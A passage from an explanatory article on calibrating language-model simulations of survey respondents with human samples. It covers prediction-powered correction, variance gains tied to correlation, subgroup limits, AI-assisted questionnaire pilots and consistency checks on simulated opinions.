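If 75 per cent of the simulated residents support the tram, and the 500 interviewed residents support it at a rate of 60 per cent in reality and 74 per cent in their simulations, then

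0.75 + (0.60 − 0.74) = 0.61

A different arrangement of the same numbers shows what the simulation contributes:

0.60 + (0.75 − 0.74) = 0.61

The 0.60 comes from the human sample. The simulation adds one point because the model predicts slightly less support among the 500 people than in the whole city, which suggests that the sample happens to include a few too many opponents. The simulation's 14-point error cancels out because it raises both the 0.75 and the 0.74. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) points out that survey statisticians have long used the same logic with simpler predictions.

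The method does not require the simulation to be accurate, but the 500 people and the 50,000 profiles must represent the same population, after weighting if necessary. If tram supporters are more willing to be interviewed, the corrected estimate will be too high, as an ordinary poll's would be. The city must also use the same model and prompt for both sets of profiles. Asking the model repeatedly about the same resident does not add residents to the sample.

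The human answers used for the correction must also not be used to build the simulation. If the city first trained the model on the 500 interviews, the model would do better on those people than on strangers, and the correction would be too small. Human answers therefore have to be divided between training and correction. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of dividing 1,000 answers in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, and their estimate was closest to the truth when they used 200 for training and 800 for the correction.

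### How many interviews it saves

An ordinary poll's uncertainty comes from how much people's answers vary. With very many simulated answers, the uncertainty of the corrected estimate comes almost entirely from how much the differences Y − f vary. If the simulation is poor, the differences can vary more than the answers themselves, and the correction then makes the estimate less precise than the 500 interviews alone. Statisticians therefore give the simulation a weight, λ:

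estimate = human mean + λ · (simulated mean in the population − simulated mean in the sample)

With λ = 0, the simulation is ignored, and λ = 1 gives the formula used above. If σ_Y and σ_f are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, ρ is the correlation between them and n is the number of people interviewed, the variance of the estimate is

(σ_Y² − 2λρσ_Yσ_f + λ²σ_f²) / n

This is lowest when λ = ρσ_Y/σ_f, and it then equals

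σ_Y² (1 − ρ²) / n

An ordinary poll has a variance of σ_Y²/n, so adding the simulation multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ². A poll of n people combined with the simulation is therefore as precise as an ordinary poll of n/(1 − ρ²) people.

| Correlation between human and simulated answers | What 500 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 521 |
| 0.44 | 620 |
| 0.57 | 741 |
| 0.70 | 980 |

The savings are large only when the correlation is high, because the formula squares the correlation. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested on new studies reached a correlation of about 0.20. At an invented price of $10 per interview, they would save the city $210. Wei and Zhu measured about 0.44 when GPT-5-mini predicted how Americans rate their own health. Park and colleagues' interview twins reached 0.57 on survey questions, but that figure is for underlying opinions, so the saving would be smaller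 than it implies. Each twin also required a long interview. None of these simulations comes close to doubling the value of the human sample.

These figures also assume an almost unlimited supply of profiles. In an example from Hou and Wang with a correlation of 0.6, combining 100 people with 900 further profiles gives an estimate as precise as one from 148 people. Unlimited profiles would raise this to 156.

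The relevant correlation is between individual people's answers and their simulated answers. A model that gets the average right but can't predict who supports the tram saves nothing, while one that is 14 points too high for everyone may save a lot. The correlation of 0.85 that Hewitt and colleagues found for experiments is between average effects, so it can't be used in this formula. Better models should raise the individual correlations, but only up to a point, because people don't always answer the same question the same way.

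### Tests on real surveys and experiments

Krsteski and colleagues tested the correction on one question about how much Americans eat and two opinion questions, on whether people live better than their parents did and whether Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. They used four fairly small models and four ways of simulating the answers. Without correction, the estimates were off by an average of 35 to 86 per cent, depending on the method. (The abstract's lower figure of 24 per cent comes from a comparison without a language model.) With 100 human answers and the best weighting, the average error fell to between 2.8 and 5.4 per cent.

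Most of that improvement came from the 100 people, whose answers alone would have given a fairly accurate estimate. The average λ was only 0.05 to 0.3, so the simulated answers had little influence. They improved precision by an average of between 1 and 7 per cent. The largest gain was 14 per cent, for food intake, where the personas drew on what the same people had eaten on an earlier day. With λ fixed at 1, precision got worse on all three questions, and was on average what about 60 to 70 people would have given without simulated answers.

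The gain was similar in a much larger experiment. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats human answers as the standard and simulated answers as extra observations that may be inaccurate. According to Hullman and colleagues, the researchers combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones to estimate what influences such decisions. Even with ten simulated decisions for every human one, the combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions, a gain of about 13 per cent. That gain is useful if people are expensive to recruit.

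Wei and Zhu ran the broadest test, with 37 opinion questions from the General Social Survey and 46 health questions from another large American survey. For each survey, they took more than three million profiles from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The best language models increased the value of the human sample by an average of 2.8 per cent on opinions and 2.6 per cent on health. Conventional statistical programs trained on earlier rounds of the same surveys increased it by 7.5 per cent on opinions and 12.2 per cent on health. These averages might rise a little with better weighting, since Wei and Zhu's formula gives the predictions full weight.

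A language model has an advantage when there are no earlier answers to a question to learn from. For self-rated health, a conventional program needed about 1,000 human answers to match GPT-5-mini. But 1,000 answers are already enough for a respectable survey. Hullman and colleagues raise the same doubt about calibration in general, arguing that researchers with enough people to estimate a simulation's error reliably may no longer need the simulation.

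Researchers who still want to correct simulated data with human data can use the software package *mixedsubjects* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026). It offers seven ways to estimate a treatment's effect from human and simulated participants, and calculates how to divide a budget between them.

### Why each group needs its own human sample

Caricature exaggerates the differences between groups, so its error varies by group and can't be removed by applying the same correction to everyone. In the earlier example of two equal groups, real support was 60 and 45 per cent, but the simulation gave 75 and 35. Overall support was therefore 2.5 points too high in the simulation. Subtracting 2.5 points from both groups corrects the total, but leaves the first group at 72.5 per cent and the second at 32.5. The second group's error grows from 10 to 12.5 points, and the gap between the groups is still 40 points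 instead of 15.

Krsteski and colleagues found something similar in the data on food intake. After a single overall correction, the error for men fell from 13.9 to 8.7 per cent, but the error for women rose from 4.6 to 7.3 per cent. The error also fell for each of the other five groups, which were defined by race or income.

To report a result for women, a researcher therefore has to apply the formula to women alone, using human answers from women. The correction helps small groups least. At a correlation of 0.2, adding simulated answers to those of 30 people makes the estimate only as precise as one from 31 people. The researcher also has to estimate the correction and λ from those 30 people, so both will be unreliable. Setting a fixed minimum number of people would not solve this, because the number needed depends on the group, how much its answers vary and several other conditions, according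 to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026).

The correlation can also be much lower within a group than in the whole population. Suppose 90 per cent of one party's supporters favour a policy and 10 per cent of another's do, and a simulation makes everyone in the first party favour it and everyone in the second oppose it. If the parties are the same size, the correlation across the population is 0.8, and 500 people are worth 1,389. But every simulated answer within a party is the same, so the simulation doesn't help predict which members favour the policy. The 250 people from each party are still worth only 250, so the simulation saves no money on results by party, though it can on results for the whole population.

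Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, offer a more hopeful method for groups, but with a weaker guarantee. They had sixteen models estimate what share of a population would choose each answer, and asked how many randomly chosen people would be equally accurate on average. The models were worth between 6 and 23 people on older surveys, and between 7 and 49 on polls conducted after their training. A researcher can then treat a model worth r people as r additional respondents:

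estimate = (n · human result + r · simulated result) / (n + r)

If 60 per cent of 100 people express support and a model's estimate of 75 per cent is given the weight of 25 people, the combined estimate is 63 per cent. Unlike prediction-powered inference, this method lets some of the model's error into the estimate. It works well on average if the model is about as accurate on the new question as on similar past ones. But a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and nobody can tell beforehand whether a new question will produce such a large error.

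The method's strength is that r does not shrink with the size of the group. Claude Fable 5.2's estimates of the views of groups such as young voters or Republicans were as accurate as a survey of 27 members of the group. When Bang and colleagues also gave it the real result for the whole population, its estimates were as accurate as a survey of 163 members. On an evenly divided yes-or-no question, that reduces the typical error from almost 10 percentage points to about 4.

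Much of this gain came from adding the simulated difference between the group and everyone else to the real overall result, which alone raised the value from 27 to 116. This is the same correction that failed in the example of the two groups. It works when the model's errors for the group and for the population go in the same direction, as they mostly did in these polls, and fails when they go in opposite directions. The polls came from a single American pollster over a few weeks, and the models did worse on surveys from Africa and Latin America. One overall correction will probably help a campaign that wants a rough idea of a group's views, but checking whether it worked requires data from people in that group.

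### What a simulation can do alone

Some uses of simulated data need no correction, because the simulated answers are never treated as findings. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* takes the optimistic view that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, and that researchers can overcome the method's main weaknesses. A pilot is a small trial run meant to reveal problems before the real study begins.

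*UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for such trial runs. Fifty simulated participants answer a draft questionnaire, and another model reads their reasoning to find faults in the questions. One draft asked how often people had come across AI-generated content in the past 30 days. A persona who knew little about AI answered "Not sure" because it reasoned that it wouldn't recognise such content, while another considered itself good at spotting it and answered "Often". The question therefore mixed up how much AI content people see with how much they recognise.

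Caricature does little harm here, because an ambiguous question needs rewriting even if no real person resembles the persona that revealed the problem. Flattening is a bigger concern, since fifty personas who all read a question the same way may miss how real participants will misunderstand it. Researchers can learn from the faults the personas find, but finding none doesn't show that a questionnaire is sound.

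Hazra and colleagues compared three ways of finding faults in a survey of 42 questions. Their simulation tool reported 82 faults, and a language model that read the questionnaire without simulation reported 34. They also paid six people to complete the survey and criticise it, but only two gave any criticism. Four of the researchers rated the comments from 0 to 3. The average was 2.44 for the tool, 2.31 for the model without simulation and 1.53 for the people. The tool found 49 important faults that the model without simulation missed, and missed 11 that the model found.

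This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the simulation made the difference. The tool used Claude Opus 4.8 to find the faults, while the comparison used the older Opus 4.6. The tool also had a list of common design errors. A pilot with six anonymous participants is weaker than one in which an experienced interviewer asks people how they understood each question.

The experience of 12 researchers who tried the tool on their own studies is better evidence that it is useful. One was surveying women in Ethiopia about digital finance, and had worded her questions as if any woman who borrowed a phone borrowed it from her husband. The tool flagged that many of the women were widowed or unmarried. It also flagged that women without a phone were later asked whether "that phone" had an active SIM card, a mistake her team had already discovered during fieldwork. But the tool often overstated how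 serious a fault was. The researchers lowered its ratings of seriousness four times as often as they raised them, and more of them said it slowed them down than said it saved time.

Simulations can also suggest hypotheses, but they are poor at rejecting bad ones. Hullman and colleagues describe a project that repeated 156 experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81 per cent of the main effects found in people, but they also produced significant results for up to 83 per cent of the effects that had not been significant in people. Suppose a researcher uses a simulation with these rates to test 100 ideas, of which 10 are right. The simulation would confirm about 8 of the right ideas and 75 of the wrong ones, so about 10 per cent of the confirmed ideas would be right, the same share as before the test.

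This calculation is somewhat harsh, because some effects that were not significant in people may be real, and the two rates need not come from the same model. Statistical significance in a simulation is also a bad filter, since a researcher can make almost any difference significant by generating more answers. Ranking ideas by the size of the simulated effect makes more sense, given how well GPT-4 ranked experiments for Hewitt and colleagues. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories publish both their human results and how they used simulations to choose the studies, so that others can learn how far to trust such rankings.

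*Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* argues against replacing human participants with models. The fallacies are equating text prediction with human intelligence, treating a model as the average human, mistaking a match with human answers for an explanation of them, anthropomorphising the model, treating identities as fixed essences, and accepting model data in place of human evidence. The article still supports using models for role-play, quick tests of hypotheses and computational modelling, provided researchers check the output against human data.

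Statistical calibration avoids the last fallacy, because the result is determined by the human sample. It doesn't prevent people from confusing matching with explaining. From a corrected estimate, the city can learn that 61 per cent of residents support the tram, but its simulated residents may give different reasons from real residents, so the city has to ask people for theirs.

### Cheap checks before paying for people

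Before spending money on a human sample, researchers can test whether a simulation at least makes sense. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two such checks and applies them to six-point ratings of how much a possibly false claim could harm particular groups of people.

One check is for logical consistency. If simulated men rate a claim at 2 and simulated women at 4, the average person can't rate it at 5. For each claim, there should be a share q between 0 and 1 such that

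average = q · men's rating + (1 − q) · women's rating

A stricter version requires the same q for every claim on a topic, because the population doesn't change between claims. Neumann and colleagues tried 96 combinations of model, prompt and divisive topic. Only 12 combinations produced averages that could plausibly lie between the men's and women's ratings for at least 80 per cent of the claims. A single q could explain the results of 19 combinations.

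Part of this may be chance. If a model gives men and women the same ratings apart from random variation, the average will fall between them only about a third of the time, even without any error in logic. But the topics included abortion and immigration, and giving men and women the same ratings on those is a different problem.

The other check compares the simulation with what researchers already know. Men and women should agree on whether it is harmful to claim that a circle is round, and differ on claims about abortion. None of nine models met both expectations. One version of GPT-3.5 put men and women 3.4 points apart on abortion, but also found a small difference on the obvious claims. GPT-4 found almost no difference on either. When Neumann and colleagues compared the models with about 1,600 human ratings, the GPT-3.5 models exaggerated gender differences on less divisive topics, while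 the newer models understated them on divisive ones. Chen and colleagues, however, found that the more capable of two Claude models exaggerated group differences more, so researchers can't assume which way a new model will err.

Passing these checks doesn't show that a simulation is accurate, and fixing one fault may create another. When Neumann and colleagues trained a GPT-3.5 model on human ratings of 40 claims, the gender differences it produced matched expectations on every topic they tested, but its averages became less consistent.

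Checking a result with a second model is even cheaper, but the researcher learns very little from it. In the tests by Bang and colleagues, the two best models' results were almost three times closer to each other than to the real results. When the best model was wrong by more than five points, the second-best was wrong in the same direction 93 per cent of the time.
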